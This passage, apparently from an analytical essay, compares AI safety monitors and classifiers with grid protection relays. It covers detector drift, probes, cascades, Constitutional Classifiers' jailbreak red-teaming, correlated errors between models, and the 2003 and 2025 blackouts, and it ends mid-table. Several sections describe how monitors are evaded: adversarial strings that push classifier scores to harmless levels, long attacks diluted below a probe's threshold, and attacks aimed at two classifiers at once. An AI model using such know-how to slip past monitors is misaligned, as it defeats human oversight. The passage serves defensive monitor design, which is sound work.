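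These results overstate how well the test would work in service. The new prompts were mostly harmful and completely replaced the harmless ones. The alarm therefore shows that the mix of scores changed, which can happen while the classifier is working perfectly. In simulations where harmful prompts made up only part of the traffic, their share had to reach about 20% for the test to detect the change in 80% of trials. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. If one exchange in a million is harmful, neither method will detect when the monitor starts to miss harmful exchanges.

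The test also raises more false alarms when harmless traffic is more varied. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture of chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set the threshold using traffic from its own service and expect to set it again when usage changes.

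A successful attack may not show up in a classifier's scores. When Leong streamed prompts containing strings designed to fool one classifier, its scores fell to around 0.01, the same as for harmless traffic, and the test missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Relay engineers who face the same problem with filtered currents examine the raw samples.

A second classifier can provide a comparable check on an AI monitor, because a large disagreement between the two can reveal an attack. Leong compared an attacked classifier with Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted. The two disagreed by enough to flag an attack on 37 of 49 prompts, compared with 6 of 49 when the added strings were random. However, an attacker with access to both classifiers can target both. In another of Leong's experiments, such an attack fooled two closely related classifiers on 6 of the 13 prompts that they had originally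 recognised as unsafe.

### Estimating when the classifier is wrong

Many safety classifiers are language models, and their internal activity can contain information that their verdicts don't reflect. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train a small probe on that activity to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. If the probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict.

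The "regime-conditional" method uses one probe for the classifier's "safe" verdicts and another for its "unsafe" ones. A "safe" verdict can be wrong only because the classifier missed something harmful, and an "unsafe" verdict only because it blocked something harmless, so the two errors have opposite signs. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

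Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. The change in the share of harmless items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7. When that share fell, the probes improved both dependability and security, but when it rose, they caught more unsafe items while also blocking more items from harmless users.

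The same estimates can reveal a change in traffic without new labelled examples. An alarm sounds when low estimates of correctness become persistently more common than in normal traffic. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by gradually adding one of ten categories of harm that were absent from the probes' training data. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

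After an alarm, the operator labels fresh examples and retrains the probes. The operator deploys the new probes only if they miss and overblock about as rarely as the old ones did before the change. If they fail that test, the operator labels more examples, up to a fixed budget, and only then retrains the classifier. Retraining the probes was enough in 79 of 100 cases, or 87 when the available data limited labeling instead of the budget.

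Probes that read the classifier's internal activity are more useful than a test on its scores alone because they can correct individual mistakes. But they require access to that activity, and in Sandoval and Topcu's experiments another language model supplied the labels that defined a correct verdict. The probes are also classifiers trained on past examples, so they can be confidently wrong about strange inputs for the same reasons as the classifier they check. Sandoval and Topcu did not test the probes against attackers trying to fool them.

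### Trip, escalate or restrict

Treating every strange input as dangerous because the monitor's reading may be invalid would prevent some failures to trip but cause many spurious trips. Take the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, whose monitor already stops 9. If 1% of exchanges count as strange, tripping on all of them adds about 100,000 spurious trips a day to the existing 5,000 and catches at most one more harmful exchange. Even if a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a spurious trip, the rule does about ten times as much harm as it prevents. The extra trips would also mainly affect people who write in less common languages, submit long documents or do unusual work.

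Tripping makes more sense when the monitor has a known blind spot for a narrow group of inputs. If the monitor provides no information about the group, the probability that an input is dangerous is the group's base rate. With the same weights on missed dangers and false trips, the operator should block the whole group if more than about one in 10,000 of its members is dangerous. The operator should retry first when a retry takes little time and compute. For example, raising the token limit usually fixes an empty answer from a reasoning model.

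The operator can also escalate the case to a slower or more capable monitor, or to a person. Many systems escalate when the first monitor's score is near the threshold, but a probe that averages over 900,000 tokens gives a long attack a score far below the threshold, so the attack never reaches the second monitor. The operator should therefore also escalate based on properties of the input itself, such as its length or language. The second monitor must be able to handle those inputs and have enough capacity for a surge in escalated cases. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, while the cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55%.

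The system can also keep running but restrict what the model may do. An agent could still read files and draft changes but not delete anything or send data elsewhere, or a less capable model could answer instead. A relay that switches to a higher slope is a similar compromise, except that it makes the relay less sensitive rather than limiting the harm an agent can do.

Suppose a restriction costs a harmless user a tenth as much as a full trip and prevents 80% of the harm from a dangerous case. With a failure to trip still 10,000 times as costly as a spurious trip, the cheapest response to a group of unreadable inputs depends on its base rate:

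| Share of the group that is dangerous | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 in 80,000 | Let it through |
| Between about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 2,200 | Restrict |
| Above about 1 in 2,200 | Trip |

When restriction is an option, the probability that justifies a full trip rises from one in 10,000 to one in 2,200. These figures depend on invented values for the losses involved, but a partial response that causes little disruption will generally be best over some middle range of probabilities. Partial responses suit agents better than chat, because a single chat answer may contain all the harm and there is less to restrict.

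The base rate in such a group won't stay fixed, because attackers can choose their inputs. Long prompts may be almost all harmless until someone discovers that the monitor can't process them, which gives attackers a reason to send harmful ones. An operator who lets a group through because its base rate is low should therefore keep checking a sample of it with a monitor that can process it.

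## Combining detectors: voting, cascades and shared failures

A second monitor helps only if it works on inputs on which the first fails. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants can calculate how much an extra device improves dependability or security. The improvement depends mostly on how often the devices fail together.

### Voting schemes

Suppose several pressure sensors can shut down a pipeline. Engineers name the arrangement after the number of sensors that must detect high pressure before the system trips:

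- In a one-out-of-two scheme, either sensor can trip the system.
- In a two-out-of-two scheme, both sensors must agree.
- In a two-out-of-three scheme, any two of the three sensors must agree.

A broken sensor may go unnoticed until the pressure rises or someone runs a periodic proof test. Let λ be the rate of these hidden failures and T the time between tests. If λT is small, a sensor has a probability of about λT of failing in any one interval, and the failure happens on average halfway through. The sensor is therefore out of action for about λT/2 of the time. This fraction is its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not respond to a real danger.

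A one-out-of-two scheme fails only when both sensors are broken. At time t after a test, the probability that both are broken is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. A two-out-of-two scheme fails when either sensor is broken, so its average probability of failure is λT, twice that of a single sensor. A two-out-of-three scheme fails when both sensors in any of its three pairs are broken, so its average probability of failure is 3 × (λT)²/3 = (λT)². *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, extends the formula to any number of devices.

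*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) calculates the rate of spurious trips from how often one sensor falsely signals danger and how long a repair takes on average. If two sensors must agree to cause a trip, a spurious trip happens only when the second sensor gives a false signal before the first is repaired, which is very unlikely.

With 0.02 failures of each kind per sensor per year, yearly tests and three-day repairs, the formulas give these results:

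| Scheme | Probability of failure on demand | Value | Spurious trip rate | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 0.01 | s | 50 years |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 25 years |
| Two out of two | λT | 0.02 | 2s²R | 150,000 years |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²R | 50,000 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is far better than a single sensor on both measures. But a figure of 50,000 years is not credible, because these formulas hold only if the sensors never fail for the same reason.

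### Common-cause failures

During the North American blackout of 2003, grid operators lacked up-to-date information, partly because a data unit failed. The unit had two power supplies in case one broke, but a rise in ground voltage knocked out both, according to *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2011). This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate devices.

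The simplest model assumes that a share β of each device's failures affects all the devices at once. This adds βλT/2 to the probability of failure on demand for a one-out-of-two or two-out-of-three scheme. The rest of each formula shrinks slightly, because only 1 − β of the failures are now independent. For one out of two, the total is

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

If β is 10%, the common-cause term is 0.001, which is much larger than the independent terms:

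| Scheme | Without common causes | With a 10% common-cause share | Part due to common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 90% |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 76% |

A second sensor that can trip the system on its own now makes the system 9 times as dependable, rather than 75 times. Even a hundred sensors could not make it more than 10 times as dependable, because the common-cause failures would remain. Common causes also limit security. If 10% of false signals affect all the sensors, the two schemes that require agreement trip spuriously about once in 500 years.

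Common causes matter relatively more as devices become more reliable, since halving λ halves the common-cause term but quarters the independent one. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, each device has about a 0.9% chance of failing in a year, and common causes account for about 87% of a two-out-of-three scheme's probability of failure. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives fuller formulas from an industrial safety standard, which also include repair times and failures the equipment detects itself, but still have a separate common-cause term.

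### Fault trees for line protection

Schweitzer and colleagues used fault trees to apply similar reasoning to complete protection schemes for a transmission line. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the component failures that could cause it. The engineer multiplies probabilities where several components must all fail and adds them where any one failure is enough.

| Scheme | Faults not cleared in time | Average time between undesired trips |
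|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme | 1 in 390 | 43 years |
| Two full schemes, either can trip | 1 in 6,000 | 37 years |
| The same, with common-cause failures | 1 in 850 | 36 years |
| Three full schemes, two must agree | 1 in 6,250 | 1,090 years |
| The same, with common-cause failures | 1 in 850 | 510 years |
| Three schemes, two of which share power, communications and instrument transformers | 1 in 680 | 98 years |

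Adding a third scheme with voting greatly reduces spurious trips but hardly changes how often the system misses a fault. Common-cause failures make both the two-scheme and three-scheme designs about seven times as likely to miss a fault. Sharing equipment between two of the three schemes does slightly more damage, because losing the shared part removes two votes.

Even without common-cause failures, the voting scheme misses one fault in 6,250 because the breaker at either end of the line may fail to interrupt the current. Adding relays doesn't fix a stuck breaker, just as adding classifiers doesn't help if the software that should stop a reply doesn't work.

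Some of these figures are estimates. Schweitzer and colleagues assumed that mistakes in settings or design would disable both schemes 100 times as often as simultaneous hardware or firmware faults would. They therefore trusted careful testing and design reviews more than buying relays from two manufacturers, which may use the same components. In their model, these tests and reviews cut the two-scheme design's missed faults from one in 850 to one in 3,700.

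In Schweitzer and colleagues' comparison, using relays from different manufacturers made missed faults slightly more likely, because engineers had more kinds of settings to get wrong. But the comparison left out common-cause failures, which are the main reason to buy from two manufacturers. Schweitzer and colleagues also work for a relay manufacturer, so they have an interest in the question.

### Cascades

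Running several AI monitors on every exchange is expensive. A cascade saves money by running a cheap monitor on everything and a more expensive one only on the cases the cheap one flags. It trips only when both monitors flag a case, so it uses two-out-of-two logic.

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. Of the cases it passes on, the second stage flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The cascade's rates are then

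detection: 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

false positives: 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05%.

The second stage removes nearly all the false positives, so the operator can set the first threshold very low. But the second stage never receives the 2% of dangerous cases that the first stage misses, so the cascade cannot detect more than 98% of them, however good the second stage is. Claude Code's two-stage auto mode is also limited by what its first stage misses.

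Multiplying the rates works only if the operator has measured the second stage on cases that the first stage flags. If 95% and 0.5% are its rates on all cases, the cascade's detection rate could be anywhere from 93% to 95%, and its false positive rate anywhere from zero to 0.5%. Detection is highest when the two stages miss the same dangerous cases, because the first stage then discards none that the second would have caught. The false positive rate is highest when both stages flag the same harmless cases.

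The opposite is true when either monitor can trip alone. The second monitor then gives no protection against misses it shares with the first, while overlap in their false positives reduces the total number of spurious trips. In both cases, the operator needs to test the complete system rather than combine figures from separate tests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of combining AI monitors. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution" of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation, published in 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

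That system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the reply. Either could stop the exchange, as in a one-out-of-two scheme. However, neither evaluated the two together, so both could miss a danger apparent only from the combination.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then reads the reply together with the request as the model writes it. It used about 50% more compute than the older design. The researchers set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that neither could look more robust by tripping more often.

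Paid testers then tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues later tested a cascade and a final system in much the same way. The 95% intervals in this table are rough calculations that treat each discovery as an independent random event.

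| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval | Production traffic flagged | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% | 28 |
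| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

All the intervals overlap. If the exchange classifier were no more robust than the older pair, a result at least this favourable would occur about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A result that good would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The newer systems cannot be ranked against each other from these data.

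Even these calculations are generous, because one skilled person may send thousands of related queries, which are not independent trials. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the reward terms for the cascade test. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find the four techniques that worked on all eight questions against the older pair, and 100 hours to find the only such technique against the exchange classifier.

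#### The cheap first stage

The cascade's first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second and refused nothing itself.

If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, the first stage uses about 0.33 units per exchange on average. The second stage runs on only a tenth of exchanges, so it adds 0.1 units, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage model would have cut compute by a factor of three without a cascade.

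No single technique in the paid programme got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

#### The linear probe

The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. For each token, the probe multiplies the model's internal values by learned weights and adds up the results. The team calculated that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

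During training, the probe's score is the average over 16 consecutive tokens, which reduces the effect of any single odd token, as the ten-token average did in Google's Gemini probes. In use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens serves the same purpose with less memory.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but harmful and harmless exchanges can begin identically. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe's estimate for a shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight in training to the highest-scoring parts of each exchange, so the probe could score the opening as harmless and raise its score only when harmful content appeared.

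On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe was nearly as robust as a classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the two scores was substantially more robust than using either alone, while averaging two ordinary classifiers helped much less. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

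Cunningham and colleagues chose the averaging weights using the same data on which they reported the result, but equal weights did almost as well. They limited the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so this comparison doesn't cover the very long prompts on which some of the Gemini probes failed.

#### The combined final stage

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The final score is

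0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A weighted average of the monitors' scores takes into account how confident each monitor is, which a simple vote ignores. If the probe scores an exchange at 4 and the classifier scores it at −2, the weighted average is 1.3, which still leans towards danger. Two-out-of-two voting with thresholds at zero would have cleared the exchange because the classifier's score was negative. Averaging cannot help with exchanges that the probe never passes to the classifier.

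Anthropic ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the final stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, so the final stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates how much the new design reduced false positives, because the older figure comes from an earlier study of different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it flagged 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate was only about a third lower than that, and it was higher than the rates of the exchange classifier and the cascade. The evidence is therefore stronger for the large reduction in computation than for the fall in refusals.

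Calibrating on a public dataset also has limits. The older pair and the exchange classifier both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, yet one flagged nearly twice as much production traffic as the other.

### Correlated errors between language models

Many monitors are language models, so an operator might try to make their errors independent by choosing models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google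 and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time.

Two monitors that can only allow or block always agree when both are wrong, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same cases. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of models' mistakes after allowing for chance. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose.

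Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent errors would have made this about 0.02%. Some of these cases were ambiguous, since the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

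Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The models were right about 92% of the time on a general dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. On a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60. With correlations this high, the three models were worth only about 1.4 independent votes, even though they came from different companies.

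The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of much weaker open models. On the general dataset, adding five weak models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. A weak model's errors may be independent but too frequent for its vote to help much. On the safety dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best, at 71.3%.

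The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and Hossain and colleagues found that three Gemini models were no more correlated than leading models from different companies. Choosing another family sometimes helps, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) is right to call vendor labels "weak evidence of independence". Even so, redundancy still has some benefit. The same paper cites an experiment in which majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program reduced failures from about 387 to 131.

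All of these studies measured how models answer questions, judge text or write programs, not how they detect attacks. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested safety classifiers and found a shared weakness in products from OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. When checking replies, they detected 32%, 53% and 64% of harmful manipulation, compared with 70%, 82% and 87% of harmful content overall. If an operator blocks any reply that at least one of the three flags, multiplying their overall miss rates suggests that about 0.7% of harmful replies would get through. The same calculation for manipulation gives about 11.5%, even if the classifiers' errors within that category are independent.

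Classifiers that enforce different rules will disagree even if they all miss the same attacks, so disagreement does not prove that their errors are independent. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard agreed only moderately with two other safety classifiers, but its categories come from Meta's own usage policy.

### Choosing monitors that fail differently

If two monitors each miss a share m of attacks and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss an attack is

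m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

The table applies this formula to two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks, using some of the correlations above as illustrations.

| Correlation of misses | Source of the correlation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | Leading and weak open models, Hossain and colleagues | 1.6% |
| 0.34 | Different families, *SynthAVE* | 4.1% |
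| 0.53 | Same family, *SynthAVE* | 5.8% |
| 1 | Identical misses | 10.0% |

If two monitors are as correlated as models from the same family, adding the second and letting either one trip alone removes only about 40% of the misses, and it adds the second monitor's false positives. Attackers can make this worse by targeting both monitors at once, as Leong did with two related classifiers. An attack developed on one model is also more likely to work on a closely related one.

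A monitor from the same family as the model it watches may also be too lenient toward it. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A monitor might also accept a bad justification for a dangerous action from a model in its own family, but this experiment tested only factual answers.

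Giving the monitors different information seems more promising than buying them from different companies. Anthropic's probe and classifier combined well even though they were trained on largely the same data, probably because the probe uses internal activity and the classifier uses text. But they share a constitution, and if its rules omit a danger, both will probably miss it, just as a mistaken setting copied into two relays disables both. Having experts review the rules would address this better than adding a third monitor.

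The voting rule also has to suit the monitors. Schweitzer and colleagues recommend that relays in a two-out-of-three scheme have the same sensitivity, because two less sensitive relays can outvote the only one that detects a faint fault. Similarly, if two general monitors rarely recognised biological weapons risks, for example, they would usually outvote a monitor specialised in detecting them. The specialised monitor should be able to trip alone, with a threshold strict enough to limit its false positives.

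An operator can check for shared misses by running all the monitors on the same attacks. If two monitors each miss 20 of 200 attacks, they would share about 2 misses if their errors were independent and about 12 if the correlation were 0.56, so even a test of this size can reveal a serious overlap. The operator should count shared misses separately for each type of attack, because Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation can fall while errors concentrated in a few models make the majority vote less reliable.

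## Coordination: which layer trips first and how much it stops

When several protective devices can each stop a different amount of a system, engineers have to decide the order in which they act. They aim for selectivity, which means that the device nearest the fault acts first and disconnects as little as possible, and slower devices behind it act only if it fails. AI developers have a similar range of responses, from stopping one reply to halting development, but they have published few rules about the order in which to use them.

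### Distance relay zones

A distance relay uses impedance (the ratio of voltage to current) to estimate the distance to a fault. It usually has three zones, each with its own reach and delay. The values below come from GE Vernova's textbook chapter *Line Protection with Distance Relays* and from *Case Study* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025), which compares the practices of two American utilities, Xcel Energy and Great River Energy.

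| Zone | Typical reach | Typical delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 80–90% of the line | None | Clear most faults on the line at once |
| 2 | The whole line and at least 20% of the next | 0.2–0.5 seconds | Cover the end of the line and back up the next station |
| 3 | Past the end of the longest neighbouring line | 0.4–1.5 seconds | Back up the neighbouring lines |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line because a small measurement error could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 is set to reach past the far end, so it has to wait long enough for the next line's own protection to act first.

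Suppose lines A–B and B–C meet at station B, and a fault occurs on B–C close to B. The breaker at B takes three cycles, or a twentieth of a second, to interrupt the current. One utility in Mulawarman and colleagues' paper sets its breaker-failure timer to twice the interrupting time plus one cycle, or seven cycles here. If current is still flowing when the timer expires, the other breakers at B open. The relay at A has a zone 2 delay of 20 cycles.

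| Cycles since the fault began | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The relay at B sends a trip signal, and zone 2 at A starts its timer |
| 4 | The breaker at B opens and interrupts the current from B |
| 8 | If the breaker has stuck, the breaker-failure timer expires |
| 12 | After one cycle for an auxiliary relay, the other breakers at B have opened |
| 21 | If A is still feeding the fault, its zone 2 timer expires |
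| 24 | The breaker at A opens |

The nine cycles between the twelfth and the twenty-first allow for slow breakers and give the relay at A time to reset. With a zone 2 delay of 10 cycles, A would send its trip signal at cycle 11, just before the local backup finished, and line A–B would be lost needlessly. With a delay of two cycles, A would trip for faults near B even when the breaker at B worked correctly. The drawback of the longer delay that provides the nine-cycle margin is that a fault only A can clear lasts 0.4 seconds, six times as long as normal.

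Choosing the reach is harder, because other sources of current can make a fault look farther away. If I₁ flows from A and I₂ joins it at B, the relay at A measures

Z(A–B) + Z(B–fault) × (1 + I₂/I₁).

If each line section has an impedance of 1 ohm and the second source supplies twice the current that flows through the relay, a fault 2 ohms away appears to be 4 ohms away. An engineer could set the relay's reach to 4 ohms to cover that fault, but the relay would then reach twice as far as intended when the second source is out of service. GE Vernova advises setting the relay as if there were no second source and accepting that it will sometimes miss distant faults.

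Xcel uses remote backup even where it has local breaker-failure protection and a channel for sending trip signals to the next station, while Great River Energy mostly uses remote backup where no such channel exists. Great River Energy's engineers accept the risk that a station's battery fails completely, because that is rare and mistakes in complicated relay settings are far more common.

### August 2003: heavy load mistaken for a distant fault

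GE Vernova's chapter also rules out, without exception, any zone that reaches far enough for the relay to operate on load. On August 14, 2003, relays on the North American grid operated on load. Several lines in northern Ohio had already failed, some after touching trees, and the remaining lines were carrying their power. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped the 345-kilovolt Sammis–Star line, which had no fault.

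The relay had measured a low voltage and a very high current, which together lower the impedance, as a distant short circuit can. For example, if the voltage falls by 10% while the current doubles, the impedance falls to 45% of its earlier value. Each trip then pushed more power onto the lines still in service. In the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays with similar settings. Some of the zone 2 relays, in Michigan, reached more than 200% past their lines and had no deliberate delay for backup. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

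Investigators found that all these relays had followed their settings. The relays greatly enlarged and accelerated the blackout, though they did not start it. Overload endangered the lines slowly, by heating them until they sagged and touched something. One Ohio line had carried 160–180% of its normal load for 20 minutes before tripping that afternoon. The relays responded within seconds, as they would to a short circuit, leaving operators no time to disconnect some customers deliberately. Investigators could not say how long the lines would otherwise have lasted, but thought that even 15 minutes might have been enough for someone to recognise the problem and act.

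Line trips also helped end the cascade by separating the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid. Within the separated area, most of New England kept its power because its own supply and demand came back into balance.

NERC responded with a rule on how much load a relay must tolerate. As Mulawarman and colleagues explain, the relay must not trip at 150% of the line's highest seasonal current rating with the voltage down to 85%. The corresponding impedance is

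Z = 0.85 × V / (√3 × 1.5 × I),

where V is the normal voltage between conductors and I is the current rating. For a 345-kilovolt line rated at 2,000 amperes, this is about 56 ohms, compared with about 100 ohms at rated current and normal voltage. If the backup zone has to reach into that region, the engineer must add logic that recognises load by the angle between voltage and current and blocks the trip. This extra information improves security, at some cost in sensitivity to faults with high resistance.

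### April 2025: generators that disconnected on high voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 involved devices that protected their own equipment at the expense of the grid. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists panel members from the Spanish grid operator and regulator, but the panel's two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect.

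In the half-hour before the collapse, operators responded to two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised their voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that hold voltage down, while the voltage was low. Most Spanish wind and solar plants also helped hold the voltage down, but only in proportion to the power they were producing. When one disconnected, the voltage rose for its neighbours, which made them more likely to disconnect.

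ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, gives the main sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
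| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to France and Morocco are open |

The final report does not support a single verdict on the trips:

- Some were correct under the rules. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Above that limit, a plant was entitled to protect itself.
- Others were early. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements. Some plants had set their voltage limits too low, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.
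- Others were badly coordinated. An article in Digital Substation describes units that tripped on a voltage measured away from the point where they joined the grid, although the requirements apply at that point.
- The panel could not establish the cause of many others. The final report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), attributes this to missing fault records, so nobody can calculate what share of the trips was early.

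These categories overlap, and a plant could follow the rules and still contribute to a coordination failure. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, the same level at which some generators were free to disconnect, so there was no margin between the two. Elsewhere in Europe the upper limit is 420 kilovolts, which leaves a margin of 15 kilovolts below that trip setting.

Bialek (2026) points out in *Iberian blackout* that the first large trips happened while the transmission voltage was still below 435 kilovolts. This suggests but doesn't prove that they were early, because voltage on the lower-voltage side of a transformer can be too high while the main grid is within its limits. Transformers adjust their ratio in steps, called taps. Suppose the taps are set to deliver 225 kilovolts when the main grid is at 390. If the main grid rises to 430 before the taps move, the lower-voltage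 side reaches 248 kilovolts, above its limit of 245.

Something similar had happened that morning. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator REE, describes railway transformers that tripped shortly after 11:00 while the transmission voltage was within range. REE suggests that their owner adjusted the taps too slowly. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, emphasises the grid's weak voltage control. The two accounts are compatible, though each suits the organisations behind it. Equipment owners and the grid operator had not made sure that the voltage would be corrected before equipment began to disconnect.

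Voltage correction was slow at almost every level, while some generator relays had no delay. Tap changers have a deliberate delay to avoid needless switching. Operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected when the final voltage rise began. REE had asked for another gas-fired plant to help with voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start.

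The last automatic defence was load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation is short and the grid's frequency falls. It worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for a different kind of emergency. Disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines, which Bialek says raised the voltage and led to more generator trips.

### The layers around an AI model

Safety responses for an AI model range from stopping one reply to stopping the development of new models. The speeds in this table are rough estimates because developers seldom publish them.

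| Response | Scope | Speed | Evidence | Who decides | How it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a reply | One answer | Under a second to seconds | Classifier or probe score | Software | The user rephrases or asks something else |
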